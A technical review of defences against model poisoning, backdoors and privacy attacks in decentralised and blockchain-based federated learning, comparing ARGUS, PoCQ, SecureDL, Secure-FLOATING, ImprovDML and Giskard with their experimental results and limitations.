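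On CIFAR-10, Syros and colleagues left clipping off for roughly the first 50 rounds, because tight limits can prevent nodes' models from reaching a common starting point. A backdoor can spread during those rounds and persist afterwards. Biswas and colleagues copied the 50 unprotected rounds and the limits of 0.1 and 1. Clipping may work better than their comparison suggests, since Syros and colleagues tried several other limits on CIFAR-10 and didn't clip a node's own update on that dataset. But Syros and colleagues give no rule for choosing the limits, and they leave the study of attackers who know the defence to future work.

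### Triggers designed to avoid detection

ARGUS assumes that all attackers share one trigger, a small patch. It worked less well with some trigger shapes and positions. On CIFAR-10, attack success was 12.1% when the trigger was two separate lines and 13.1% when it was a cross in the centre of the image.

Attackers could try to make neighbours recover different patterns, for example by moving the trigger. Biswas and colleagues had attackers place the square at a new random position within a 16 × 16 region in every round. Without a defence, this attack succeeded 49.7% of the time, compared with 79.0% for a fixed square. ARGUS reduced the moving trigger's success rate to 1.7%. All of a sender's neighbours search the same model within a round, so they can still agree on the pattern if the trigger moves later.

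An attacker could also send each neighbour a model with a different trigger. Biswas and colleagues suggest exposing this by attaching a hash of the received model to each query and reply. A hash alone wouldn't prove who was lying, because a malicious neighbour could report a false hash to frame an honest sender. If senders signed their models, nodes could settle the dispute.

The group doesn't test a model that contains several triggers at once. Each node reports only its most successful pattern, so with four equally strong triggers, two nodes choosing at random would agree a quarter of the time. Repeated checks would probably still expose the sender, unless each node's data led it to the same trigger in every round.

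Attackers can also optimise the trigger while they train the model. *BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, 2026) tested 13 defences against such attacks, but not ARGUS or BadFL. The network had 20 nodes, 15% of them malicious, and each node had ten neighbours. On CIFAR-10, the strongest attack, IBA, had a success rate of at least 68% against every defence. At α = 0.5, its success rate was 79% against Multi-Krum, 81% against UBAR and 86% against BALANCE.

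The defences did better on photographs of traffic signs. With IID data, six of them kept IBA's success rate at 10% or less, but at α = 0.5 only three kept it below 50%, and it reached 84% against Multi-Krum. Bouchiha and colleagues report the highest attack success on any honest node, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the averages for ARGUS. Still, they show that good results against a fixed square don't reliably predict results against optimised triggers. ARGUS might also be less effective if an optimised trigger were too faint or spread out for its search.

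### What the convergence theorem covers

Biswas and colleagues prove that rejecting some honest models by mistake slows training but doesn't prevent it from converging. After T rounds, the average squared size of the gradient is at most on the order of

LΔ₀/T + √[LΔ₀Cβ(ς² + σ²)/(nT)] + ∛[L²Δ₀²C(ς² + σ²)/T²]

Here n is the number of nodes, Δ₀ is how far the initial loss is above its minimum, and L limits how quickly the gradient can change. σ² is the noise from random batches, and ς² measures how much the nodes' data differ. C and β depend on the network and on how often nodes reject honest models. All three terms shrink to zero as T grows, whereas the term for accepted malicious models in BALANCE's bound does not.

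However, this theorem applies only after honest nodes have ejected every attacker. It also assumes that honest neighbours always remain trusted, that nodes take one training step per round, and that each node has the same number of neighbours. A second result covers the whole run, but it assumes that the attackers' earlier influence leaves the honest models within fixed limits and that the detection rate is constant, as in the optimistic ejection estimate.

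Neither result guarantees that the backdoor disappears. The gradient measures how much a model could still improve on honest data, and it can be small even if the model keeps a backdoor from before the attackers were ejected.

### The cost of searching every class

The search takes far more time than the cross-checking. The number of small gradient calculations it needs per round is roughly the number of neighbours times the number of classes times the number of adjustment steps. On TinyImageNet, that is 3 × 200 × 3 = 1,800, while a node trains on only 60 batches per round. ARGUS increased the time per round from 33 to 292 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor. On FEMNIST, which has 62 classes, the time rose from 21 to 77 seconds. Communication hardly increased, because patterns are tiny compared with models.

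The overhead doesn't depend on the size of the network or of a node's dataset, so it matters less when nodes train for longer between exchanges. Biswas and colleagues suggest that once a node has flagged a class, it could concentrate on that class and only spot-check the others.

ARGUS would be hard to use in moving vehicles, even with a faster search. A vehicle may lose contact with the sender within seconds, and it would also have to reach the sender's other neighbours. The published version also works only for image classifiers. The random forests in MA-CIDS have no gradients to search, and structural similarity compares images, not lists of speeds and positions.

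### Triggers that belong to the scene

The trigger can be a natural feature of the image instead of an added patch. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) describes semantic backdoors, which produce the attacker's chosen answer on unmodified images. For example, a vehicle's classifier might read every stop sign with snow on it as a speed limit sign. Snowfall would then trigger the backdoor without the attacker tampering with the sign or the camera.

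*Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) shows how attackers can create training data for this kind of backdoor in a system with a server. They use an image-editing model to add a realistic feature to ordinary photographs, such as black sunglasses on a face, then train their own model on both the original and edited photographs.

ARGUS isn't designed to find such triggers. It searches for one small pattern that works when added to many different images, but sunglasses change size, angle and position with the face. Even if two nodes found patterns related to sunglasses, the patterns could cover different pixels, so their structural similarity might be too low to count as a match. Biswas and colleagues leave semantic triggers to future work, including whether such attacks are practical in decentralised learning.

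## Making the checkers' verdicts checkable: PoCQ

An ARGUS node can't check whether a sender's other neighbours are lying, because the replies depend on those neighbours' private images. Any verdict based on private test data has this problem. Abed and colleagues designed PoCQ (Proof of Contribution Quality) so that other nodes can recalculate most of a verdict and permanently remove a validator whose vote doesn't match the evidence.

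### Committees that vote on private test scores

In several earlier systems, a committee of nodes judges each update, which is the change a node's training makes to a shared model. The systems record the results on a blockchain, a log that many nodes copy and extend in blocks. Each block contains a hash of the previous one, so nobody can alter an old entry unnoticed. In *A Blockchain-based Decentralized Federated Learning Framework with Committee Consensus* (2020), committee members score updates on their own local data, and the nodes with the best scores form the next committee. The blockchain preserves those scores but can't show whether the members scored honestly.

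In *Robust Blockchained Federated Learning with Model Validation and Proof-of-Stake Inspired Consensus*, Chen, Asif and colleagues (2021) use a majority vote to limit the harm one dishonest judge can do. In their system, VBFL, some nodes train models and others, called validators, judge them. The group first had validators compare each received model's accuracy with that of the previous shared model. This failed because honest models also lost accuracy sharply after a little local training. Each validator therefore trains its own copy of the shared model for one epoch, a single pass through its data, and votes against any received model whose accuracy is more than 8 percentage points below that of its copy.

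With three of 20 nodes adding random noise to their models, VBFL reached 87% accuracy on MNIST, more than seven times the accuracy of plain averaging. It did about as well when the three malicious nodes also reversed their votes as validators. But each round had five validators, so the malicious nodes could outvote the others only if all three were validators at once, which would happen in less than 1% of rounds with random roles. Every node also used the complete MNIST test set, so differences in test data could not make honest validators disagree. The group chose the 8-point limit from logs that showed which nodes were malicious, information a real validator would not have.

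*Blockchain-Enabled Federated Learning Approach for Vehicular Networks* (Sultana, Hossain and colleagues, 2023) applied the same design and limit to 20 simulated vehicles, three of them malicious, and reported 91.92% accuracy. The vehicles classified MNIST digits, so the result is little evidence of how well the method would work on road data.

A later system, LBFL, also uses a committee and one epoch of retraining. According to Abed and colleagues, it credits workers for the dataset sizes and epoch counts they report, which other nodes have no good way to verify.

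### How a PoCQ round works

All nodes start a round from the same shared model:

1. Each worker trains the model and publishes a hash of its update. It also publishes the size of the change in each weight matrix, a block of the network's parameters. The test network has four such matrices.
2. Once the block containing these commitments has closed, each worker sends its full update to between four and six validators. A public formula selects them using the previous block's hash, so any node can check the assignments.
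3. Each validator confirms that the update matches the published hash and sizes.
4. It compares the update's size and direction with those of the other updates it holds, including its own, and publishes its vote together with the measurements.
5. The nodes count the votes, weighting each by the validator's reputation, and accept the update if more than half of the weight supports it.
6. A leader, chosen by a lottery that favours nodes with high reputations, averages the accepted updates. The leader gives more weight to senders with high reputations and adds the round's votes and commitments to the blockchain.

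Workers must commit to their updates before they see anyone else's, so an attacker can't fit its update to the honest updates of the same round unless other nodes share theirs outside the protocol.

### Working through one vote

The validator's reference consists of all the updates it holds except the one it is judging. For each weight matrix, it calculates

ratio = size of the worker's change / median size in the reference

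It flags the matrix if the ratio is above 2.5 or below 0.1, and rejects the update if it flags at least two matrices. It then takes the median of the reference updates parameter by parameter, and rejects the worker's update if its cosine similarity to this median is below −0.1.

Suppose an honest worker's update has these sizes:

| Weight matrix | Worker's change | Median in the reference | Ratio | Flagged? |
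|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.25 | no |
| 2 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 | no |
| 3 | 14.0 | 5.0 | 2.8 | yes |
| 4 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | no |

The update passes the size test because only one matrix is outside the limits. Abed and colleagues allow one exception because unusual data can make an honest update differ in a single matrix. If the cosine is 0.15, the update also passes the direction test, and the validator votes to accept it.

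If the worker had reversed every sign, all four ratios would stay the same, but the cosine would be −0.15 and the validator would reject the update. The direction test can still miss a reversed update. For example, if the original had a cosine of 0.08, the reversed version would have −0.08 and pass. The limit is below zero so that validators don't reject honest nodes whose updates have little in common with the rest.

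### Catching a dishonest vote

Suppose the validator tries to reject this honest update. If it votes "invalid" but publishes the true measurements, its vote contradicts them. If it raises the ratio for matrix 4 to 3.0 to create a second flag, any node can recalculate the correct value, because the sizes and the validator assignments are public.

The validator could instead publish a false cosine of −0.3. Other nodes can't check this value from the blockchain because they would need the updates themselves, but the rejected worker can challenge the vote. The validator must then reveal its own update and the others in its reference, and it can't substitute any of them because their hashes are already on record. Any node can use these updates to recalculate the cosine. A validator that doesn't respond loses the challenge, and a worker whose challenge fails loses reputation. A challenge also exposes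 the updates of nodes that have no part in the dispute.

Only a rejected worker can challenge a vote, so if a validator reports a false cosine to protect a malicious partner, nobody who objects can challenge it. The partner needs a majority of its validators to be accomplices to get a reversed update accepted. With five validators, random assignment and equal reputations, the chance of this is 1% when 4 of 20 nodes are malicious and 24% when 8 are. The group's experiments include validators that reject everything, but none that protect a partner.

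### Permanent removal and temporary suspension

A node is permanently removed for provable misconduct, which includes casting a false vote, submitting an update that doesn't match its commitment, and reusing a hash that it or another node has already submitted. The hash covers only the update and not the sender's identity, so an attacker who sees an honest node's commitment before the blockchain records it could register the same hash first. The honest node would then look like the copier, although Abed and colleagues state that an honest node can't trigger these checks. Hashing the sender's key together with the update would let the nodes identify the real owner at the reveal step.

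A rejected update may come from an honest node with unusual data, so it only lowers the sender's reputation, R, which starts at 0.5 and can range from 0 to 1:

- after an accepted update, R′ = 0.9R + 0.1
- after a rejected update, R′ = 0.9R − 0.1

If a node's reputation R falls below 0.1, it can't submit updates or vote for five rounds. It then returns with a reputation of 0.5. Each further suspension lasts twice as long as the previous one. A node that starts at 0.5 is suspended after three rejections in a row, and a node with a reputation of 1 after six. Reputations don't change in the first five rounds, when updates vary most.

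An attacker can avoid suspension by misbehaving less often. If it sends a bad update every third round and its other updates pass, its reputation stays above 0.26. The validators can still reject each bad update, but the attacker keeps its vote.

### Five attacks on medical images

Abed and colleagues tested PoCQ on PathMNIST, a set of colon-tissue images in nine classes. They simulated 20 nodes, four of them malicious, for 50 rounds, with both IID data and non-IID data (α = 0.5). In the table, recall is the share of malicious updates that PoCQ excluded, and precision is the share of excluded updates that were malicious.

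| Attack | What attackers send | Non-IID: recall / precision | IID: recall / precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | their own update plus random noise | 93% / 99% | 100% / 99.5% |
| Sign flip | their own update with every sign reversed | 91% / 100% | 76.5% / 100% |
| Fang | an update optimised against a copy of the defence | 7.5% / 29% | 20% / 95% |
| Min-Max | the most harmful update that is no farther from any honest update than honest updates are from one another | 5% / 62.5% | 6% / 100% |
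| LIE | the honest average, shifted within the normal range | 0% / 0% | 2% / 44% |

PoCQ caught the two crude attacks reliably but missed most of the sophisticated ones. LIE updates looked more normal than honest ones, with an average cosine similarity to the reference of 0.69, compared with 0.23. For Fang, Min-Max and LIE, the researchers gave the attackers all the honest updates, access that PoCQ's commitments would normally prevent.

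PoCQ's average precision across the five attacks was 49% higher than the better rival's on non-IID data and 206% higher on IID data. The accuracy figures also include a run without attackers.

| System | Recall, non-IID / IID | Precision, non-IID / IID | Honest updates excluded, non-IID / IID | Accuracy, non-IID / IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoCQ | 39% / 41% | 58% / 88% | 1.1% / 0.2% | 76.8% / 78.2% |
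| VBFL | 29% / 34% | 39% / 17% | 7.7% / 35.7% | 76.1% / 78.0% |
| LBFL | 58% / 62% | 18% / 29% | 76.5% / 45.6% | 71.0% / 77.7% |
| Plain average | none | none | none | 74.9% / 77.4% |

PoCQ's clearest advantage is that it rarely rejects honest updates. It let through about 60% of malicious updates, and its accuracy was less than one percentage point above VBFL's. Most of its lead over plain averaging on non-IID data came from the sign-flipping attack, where PoCQ reached 77.2% accuracy and plain averaging reached 67.9%. Under the Fang and LIE attacks, plain averaging did slightly better than PoCQ, because four attackers whose updates stayed within the normal range did little harm.

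VBFL did better than PoCQ against the Min-Max attack on IID data, excluding 83% of the malicious updates rather than 6% and reaching 77.8% accuracy rather than 76.2%. Testing a model's predictions can therefore reveal damage that checking the size and direction of its update misses.

The comparison may be unfair to VBFL. Abed and colleagues say its validators retrain every received model, but in the algorithm Chen and colleagues published, a validator trains one reference copy and only tests the received models. On IID data, VBFL also kept its original limit, which came from MNIST and may not suit tissue images. On non-IID data, Abed and colleagues loosened the limits for VBFL and LBFL because training would otherwise have stalled.

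Another test varied the strength of the random noise. PoCQ caught 93% of malicious updates at a noise level of 0.004 but only 13% at 0.002. Abed and colleagues conclude that weaker noise leaves little to defend against. However, accuracy at the weakest level, 0.0005, was 74.7%, about three points below the result without attackers. Either this noise did some harm or results vary by more than the difference between PoCQ and VBFL.

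Each PoCQ validator spent 125 milliseconds per round on checking, compared with 253 for LBFL and 1,530 for VBFL. Verifying signatures took another 171 milliseconds, so the complete PoCQ protocol took 296 milliseconds, slightly less than LBFL's 308. PoCQ added about 8% to a round in which local training took 3.6 seconds.

An earlier version of PoCQ compared only the overall size of an update with that of the validator's own update. The group reported that this version detected every attacker in tests on three datasets. The group tested the revised version against a wider range of attacks, but only on PathMNIST.

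### Lying validators and free riders

Abed and colleagues tested PoCQ against dishonest checkers by having three, six or nine of the 20 nodes vote against every update they received. PoCQ removed all of them without removing any honest nodes, and accuracy stayed between 75.8% and 76.8%. In every case, the proof was a vote that didn't match the measurements. The results therefore don't show how well challenges would deal with a dishonest checker that publishes a false cosine to support its vote.

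Removing liars can also help other attackers. In another run, six nodes lied about others' updates while four sent poisoned updates using the Fang attack. PoCQ removed the six liars, which left four poisoners among 14 nodes. It then suspended four honest nodes, so the poisoners made up 40% of the ten still active, and accuracy fell to 67.7%.

The group also tested free riders, which submit updates without training in order to receive the finished model. PoCQ removed all four that resubmitted their own earlier updates unchanged and all four that copied a neighbour's update exactly, because the hashes of those updates were already on the blockchain. Even a small alteration produces a new hash, and PoCQ excluded two of the four free riders that altered their own old updates and none of the four that altered a neighbour's current update.

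The undetected copies did no measurable harm, and accuracy was 77.2%. They should also be hard to make in practice. A free rider must commit before any updates become visible, so it could copy a neighbour's current update only if the neighbour shared it privately. It could still alter an update from the previous round that it had received as a validator, but the tests don't cover this.

### When attackers control the median

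PoCQ's reference comes from the same nodes it judges. If most updates in a reference have reversed signs, the median points the wrong way and honest updates look malicious. With 8 of 20 nodes flipping signs, PoCQ rejected 11% of honest updates but still reached 77.6% accuracy. With 10, it rejected 96% of honest updates, and accuracy fell to 13.2%, close to the 11% expected from guessing. VBFL and LBFL also failed, with accuracies of 18.6% and 4.7%.

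Abed and colleagues place the limit on malicious nodes just below half the network, but attackers can form a majority well before that among the updates that a single validator uses as its reference. Suppose 8 of 20 nodes are malicious, and an honest validator compares an honest worker's update with its own and four others. If the assignment is random, there is a 21% chance that most of these five updates are malicious. The other validators' votes can correct the resulting mistakes as long as most of those validators have better references.

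Random noise is easier to withstand because the attackers' updates point in unrelated directions and can't jointly shift the median. Even with 11 of 20 nodes sending noise, PoCQ reached 73.1% accuracy.

### Identities and the blockchain

The limit of one half applies to identities rather than people. If four attackers in a network with 16 honest nodes register 12 more keys, they control 16 of 32 identities, enough to defeat the median. A removed attacker could also return with a new key and a fresh reputation, much as a vehicle could change certificates to escape DEFEND's ratings. PoCQ relies on a public key infrastructure, a system for linking keys to participants. An authority could issue one key to each hospital, but every node would then have to trust that authority.

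Another option is to charge for identities, as Lin, Xie and colleagues (2026) do in *DICE* by requiring validators to pay a deposit, so that an attacker needs more money to gain more votes. Validators also commit to their results before revealing them, which stops a lazy validator from copying another's answer. In PoCQ, copying would usually fail because validators have different references and therefore different measurements. Lin and colleagues still assume the blockchain itself is reliable.

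PoCQ makes the same assumption, and its leader assembles the block whose hash determines the next round's validators. A malicious leader could try slightly different versions of the block, for example with different timestamps, until the hash selected validators favourable to its partners. The leader also averages the accepted updates, but the blockchain contains only their hashes and sizes, so most nodes can't recalculate the result. Abed and colleagues don't explain how those nodes would check it.

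### Proving a test score without revealing the data

An update's size and direction don't directly measure how the model behaves. An attacker could train a backdoor into a model while keeping its update within PoCQ's limits, and the group's experiments include no backdoors. Detecting a backdoor requires some test of the model's predictions, which brings back the problem of verdicts based on private data.

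Zero-knowledge proofs solve part of this problem by letting someone prove that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs. In *ZKP-FedEval* (Commey, Appiah and colleagues, 2025), a participant proves that its loss is below a set limit without revealing the loss. In *ZK-HybridFL* (Taherpour and Wang, 2026), each node commits to its model and a private batch of test examples, then proves what loss the model has on that batch. Nodes have to trust a committee to set up the proof system, but afterwards any of them can verify a proof without seeing the examples.

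The proof guarantees the arithmetic but not the choice of examples. In both systems, the node that submits the result also supplies the test data, so an attacker can choose examples that its model classifies well. A backdoored model would have a low loss on images without the trigger, so the attacker could give a valid proof using only those images.

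## Checking models without exposing them: SecureDL

PoCQ keeps full updates off the blockchain, but each sender still has to show its update to at least four validators. A node that can test a neighbour's model can also use it to learn about the neighbour's data. Cryptography can hide individual models and reveal only their average, but this also hides which models are poisoned. SecureDL therefore checks the models' parameters while the models stay hidden.

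### What a model reveals about its training data

Pasquini and colleagues showed how a node can recover training images from the models it receives. Suppose node V has two neighbours, U and an attacker, who are also linked to each other. For one parameter, V sends 1.2, U sends 0.9 and the attacker sends 1.5, so the attacker can average them to get V's merged value, 1.2. V then trains on one batch of images and sends 1.1. The change of −0.1 comes entirely from that batch. By repeating this for every parameter, the attacker obtains V's gradient and can search for images that would produce it. In a test on CIFAR-10, they reconstructed images from a batch of 16 in this way. Checking neighbours' models would not detect this attack, because the attacker sends only honestly trained models.

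This attack requires a link to each of the victim's neighbours, but El Mrini, Cyffers and Bellet (2024), in *Privacy Attacks in Decentralized Learning*, also reconstructed data from nodes that were not the attacker's neighbours. *Topology-Dependent Privacy Bound For Decentralized Federated Learning* (2023) tested a milder attack, which guesses whether a particular image was in the training data. With ten nodes training on CIFAR-10, the attack worked better as more nodes colluded, and better still in networks where a few nodes had many of the links.

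### Calculating with numbers that nobody sees

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result without showing one another their inputs. In one common method, secret sharing, each party splits its number into random parts, called shares, and gives one to each party. Khan and Ozbay (2025), in *Secure FLOATING*, give an example with three nodes:

| | Private number | Share for node 1 | Share for node 2 | Share for node 3 |
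|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Node 2 | 5.5 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Node 3 | 4.5 | 5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

Each node adds up the shares it holds and announces the subtotal. (The paper gives node 2's subtotal as 2, but it must be 3 for the total to be 10.) All three nodes learn the total without seeing one another's numbers. Real systems draw shares from a huge range of whole numbers, so that a single share reveals nothing.

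If nodes 1 and 2 collude, they can subtract their own numbers from the total of 10 to find node 3's. Secret sharing can't prevent this, because they need only the total and their own numbers.

Nodes can add shares without communicating, but multiplication requires them to exchange messages. They also need shares of three numbers prepared in advance: random a and b, and their product c. To multiply x by y, they reveal only x − a and y − b, which look random, and use

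xy = c + (x − a)b + (y − b)a + (x − a)(y − b)

If x = 6, y = 7, a = 2 and b = 5, this gives 10 + 20 + 4 + 8 = 42. Every multiplication uses up a fresh set of prepared numbers.

### How SecureDL tests hidden models

Ghavamipour, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Aggregation for Decentralized Learning with Byzantine-Robustness*, designed SecureDL for networks in which all n nodes can communicate with one another. A round works as follows:

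1. Each node trains its model, splits it into shares and distributes them.
2. For every pair of nodes i and j, all the nodes jointly calculate the cosine similarity of the two models.
3. They compare the hidden result with a threshold, and replace j's model with zeros if it falls short.
4. They rescale each accepted model to the size of node i's own.
5. They add the accepted models to node i's own, divide by n, and reveal the result to node i.

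Cosine similarity and rescaling require square roots and division, which the nodes approximate with about 15 repeated steps of multiplication and addition.

Suppose node i has the model (3, 4), which has size 5. An attacker sends (40, 30), which is the honest model (4, 3) multiplied by ten. Its cosine similarity to node i's model is 0.96, so the nodes accept it, but they shrink it to size 5, which gives (4, 3). As in Sentinel, a sign-reversed model fails the direction test.

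As in BALANCE, each node compares the models it receives with its own, so the check doesn't need an honest majority. However, SecureDL's direction test can be much looser. In the paper's illustration, nodes reject only models with a negative similarity, so directions can differ by up to 90 degrees, whereas BALANCE's starting limit allows at most 17.

The group's convergence proof assumes IID data and a strongly convex loss. It also divides the sum in step 5 by the number of accepted models, but the printed algorithm divides by n, which shrinks the result whenever the nodes reject a model.

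Each node is supposed to learn only its own merged model, but the comparison in step 3 reveals its result, so the nodes apparently also learn which models failed. An attacker could use this information to adjust its next model. Partly for this reason, Lesaignoux and colleagues hide such decisions from the participants in their server-based system.

### Accuracy under attack

Ghavamipour and colleagues tested SecureDL with ten nodes and IID data. Two nodes were malicious in the single attacks and four in the combined attack, which mixed all the others. One of the rival methods, Mozi, is an earlier design by Guo and colleagues that checks distance and then loss, as UBAR does. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10:

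| Method | No attack | Sign flip | Scaling | Noise | Label flip | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 84.2% | 53.8% | 13.4% | 16.3% | 60.3% | 10.2% |
| Krum | 82.2% | 73.6% | 74.3% | 73.3% | 73.0% | 73.5% |
| Median | 83.5% | 80.4% | 77.6% | 82.6% | 80.3% | 80.8% |
| BRIDGE | 83.3% | 81.9% | 81.6% | 81.3% | 81.3% | 80.1% |
| Mozi | 83.4% | 82.1% | 82.0% | 81.6% | 82.6% | 79.5% |
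| SecureDL | 82.3% | 81.4% | 76.4% | 81.6% | 75.1% | 80.1% |

SecureDL roughly matched the best methods that don't hide the models in three of the five attacks. It did worst against label flipping, plausibly because a model trained on wrong labels can still point in roughly the same direction as an honest one. Accuracy fell by six percentage points under the scaling attack, which is harder to explain because rescaling should turn an enlarged honest model back into a normal one.

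On images of house numbers and clothing, SecureDL was usually within about one point of the best rival method. On MNIST, it performed about as well as Mozi even when 80% of nodes were malicious. The experiments didn't cover non-IID data, backdoors or an attacker that adapts to the threshold.

### What SecureDL costs and whom it trusts

With the CIFAR-10 network, the cosine, comparison and rescaling steps together took 0.3 seconds per round for 3 nodes, 2.2 seconds for 10 and 15.9 seconds for 30. These times come from a local computing cluster and exclude preparing the random numbers used for multiplication. Communication grows with the cube of the number of nodes, so three times as many nodes send about 27 times as much data.

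SecureDL's privacy proof holds even if all but one of the nodes collude, but it covers only the calculation, not what the colluders can infer from the result. If every node except C colludes, they can subtract their own models from a merged model that includes C's to get the exact direction of C's model. They don't learn its original size, because the nodes have rescaled it, but that size is probably close to that of their own models.

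Two colluders may be enough in a larger group. Each receives a merged model that combines only the models that pass the check against its own reference. If C's model is the only difference between their lists of accepted models, they can undo the rescaling and subtract one sum from the other to isolate C's direction. Pasquini and colleagues describe the same trick for secure averages in general, using two attackers whose sets of neighbours differ by one node.

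The proof also assumes that colluders are merely curious and follow the protocol. The attackers in the accuracy tests poisoned their models but handled everyone's shares correctly. A node that falsified shares during the calculation could corrupt the result. Ghavamipour and colleagues explain that authentication codes can expose false shares, but the version they implemented protects only against curious nodes. The nodes also need every share to recover a result, so a node that disconnects can stop the round, which would be a serious problem for moving vehicles.

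### Why not run the hidden models?

A behavioural check could catch some harmful models that SecureDL's direction test misses, but running a hidden neural network takes far more computation than comparing hidden parameters. The network that Ghavamipour and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 has about 550,000 parameters, so one cosine similarity takes about 1.6 million hidden multiplications, roughly three per parameter, followed by a single comparison with the threshold.

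Judging by its layer sizes, the same network needs about 39 million multiplications to process one image, because it reuses its parameters at many positions. It also needs about 158,000 comparisons, mostly to set negative values to zero between layers. Testing each model on 100 images would therefore take nearly 4 billion multiplications and 16 million comparisons.

Hidden comparisons require a particularly large amount of computation. Lesaignoux and colleagues explain that a hidden comparison usually has to take as many steps as the worst case requires, since stopping early would reveal something about the numbers. Designers can replace some of a network's operations with polynomials, which need only addition and multiplication, but this changes the model's predictions slightly.

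### Secure-FLOATING: checking the driver instead of the model

Khan and Ozbay's system, Secure-FLOATING, checks nodes' announced paths instead of testing their hidden models. The nodes are cars, scooters and pedestrians' phones, which already tell others nearby where they plan to be over the next few seconds or minutes. Each node predicts its neighbours' paths and endorses a neighbour if the prediction is close enough to the announcement. The nodes also train a shared prediction model, using secret sharing and added noise to protect individual contributions. A node's contribution counts only if at least 51% of its neighbours endorse its path.

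This check requires little computation, but it doesn't examine the contribution itself. A car could announce its path truthfully and still send a poisoned model. Another problem is that nodes add up the shares of all contributions before they know who has a majority. They can't remove a contribution from the sum afterwards, so they would need to finish voting first.

Khan and Ozbay tested the system on simulated traffic in New York. With half the nodes announcing false paths and a radio range of 300 metres, about 75% of nodes were endorsed, which the paper presents as evidence of robustness. But if only half the nodes were honest, at least a quarter of all nodes, or half of the attackers, must have been endorsed despite lying. The threat model also excludes sophisticated collusion and attackers with multiple identities, although a few accomplices could decide a 51% vote in a small neighbourhood.

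### Hiding data with noise

A node can also protect its data by adding random noise to its model before sending it. Neighbours can still inspect the model, but the noise makes honest models look less alike. Suppose two honest nodes have identical models with 500,000 parameters, and each adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every parameter. The Euclidean distance between the models is then about 0.01 × √(2 × 500,000) = 10. A distance check has to accept models this far apart, so an attacker can shift its model by the same distance in one harmful direction. Averaging partly cancels the honest nodes' noise but not the attacker's shift.

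Differential privacy is the usual measure of this protection. It limits how much a change in the protected data can affect the probability of any result. Apart from a small chance of failure, the probability can change by a factor of at most e^ε, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000.

*ImprovDML* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adds noise to each node's gradients and then merges models using a rule that limits the influence of malicious neighbours. The merged model is always a weighted average of the honest neighbours' models. The method protects against curious neighbours, malicious nodes and outside eavesdroppers because each node adds its own noise instead of trusting others to do so.

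However, the merging rule's guarantee holds only if the malicious share of a node's neighbours is below 1/(d + 1), where d is the number of parameters. Liu and colleagues tested 14 robots, one of them malicious, with a network of 17 parameters if we count the usual offsets. A robot linked to the malicious one would need at least 19 neighbours to meet this condition, but there were only 13 other robots, so the guarantee didn't cover the experiment if they merged all the parameters together. With a 500,000-parameter model, a node would need more than 500,000 neighbours for each malicious one.

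With a noise level of 2.0, ImprovDML was more accurate than an earlier private method, and the noise stopped an attempt to reconstruct a data point. But this noise level corresponds to an ε of 865, which provides no meaningful privacy guarantee. Liu and colleagues prefer a different measure, which gives a value of 1.45 for the same noise. The lower number partly reflects a weaker requirement, because their measure requires less protection between datasets that are far apart.

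In *Giskard*, Touat, Sabater and colleagues (2026) measured how the placement of noise affects robustness. Their system uses secure computation to find an approximate median of each parameter. Participants repeatedly answer whether their value is below a proposed number, and small committees add up the hidden answers. The committees add noise only to the totals, so the noise doesn't distort individual models before the check.

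The group compared Giskard with methods that add noise to every model first, using 11,850 participants, 24% of them malicious, and non-IID images of handwriting. At ε = 10, Giskard was about 56 percentage points more accurate under a sign-flipping attack. At ε = 100, which allows much less noise, its lead shrank to about 3 points. Under an attack designed to defeat medians, Giskard reached 63.1% accuracy at ε = 100, while the methods that added noise first reached 16.0% and 10%. The comparison included no attack-free runs, so the noise itself may have caused part of the loss.

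Touat and colleagues obtained these results from simulations that left out the cryptography. The full protocol tolerates collusion among just under a quarter of participants, but it requires a prohibitive amount of communication. They calculated that with 1,000 participants, 10% of them malicious, the busiest participant would have to send and receive 392 gigabytes to find the median of a single parameter.
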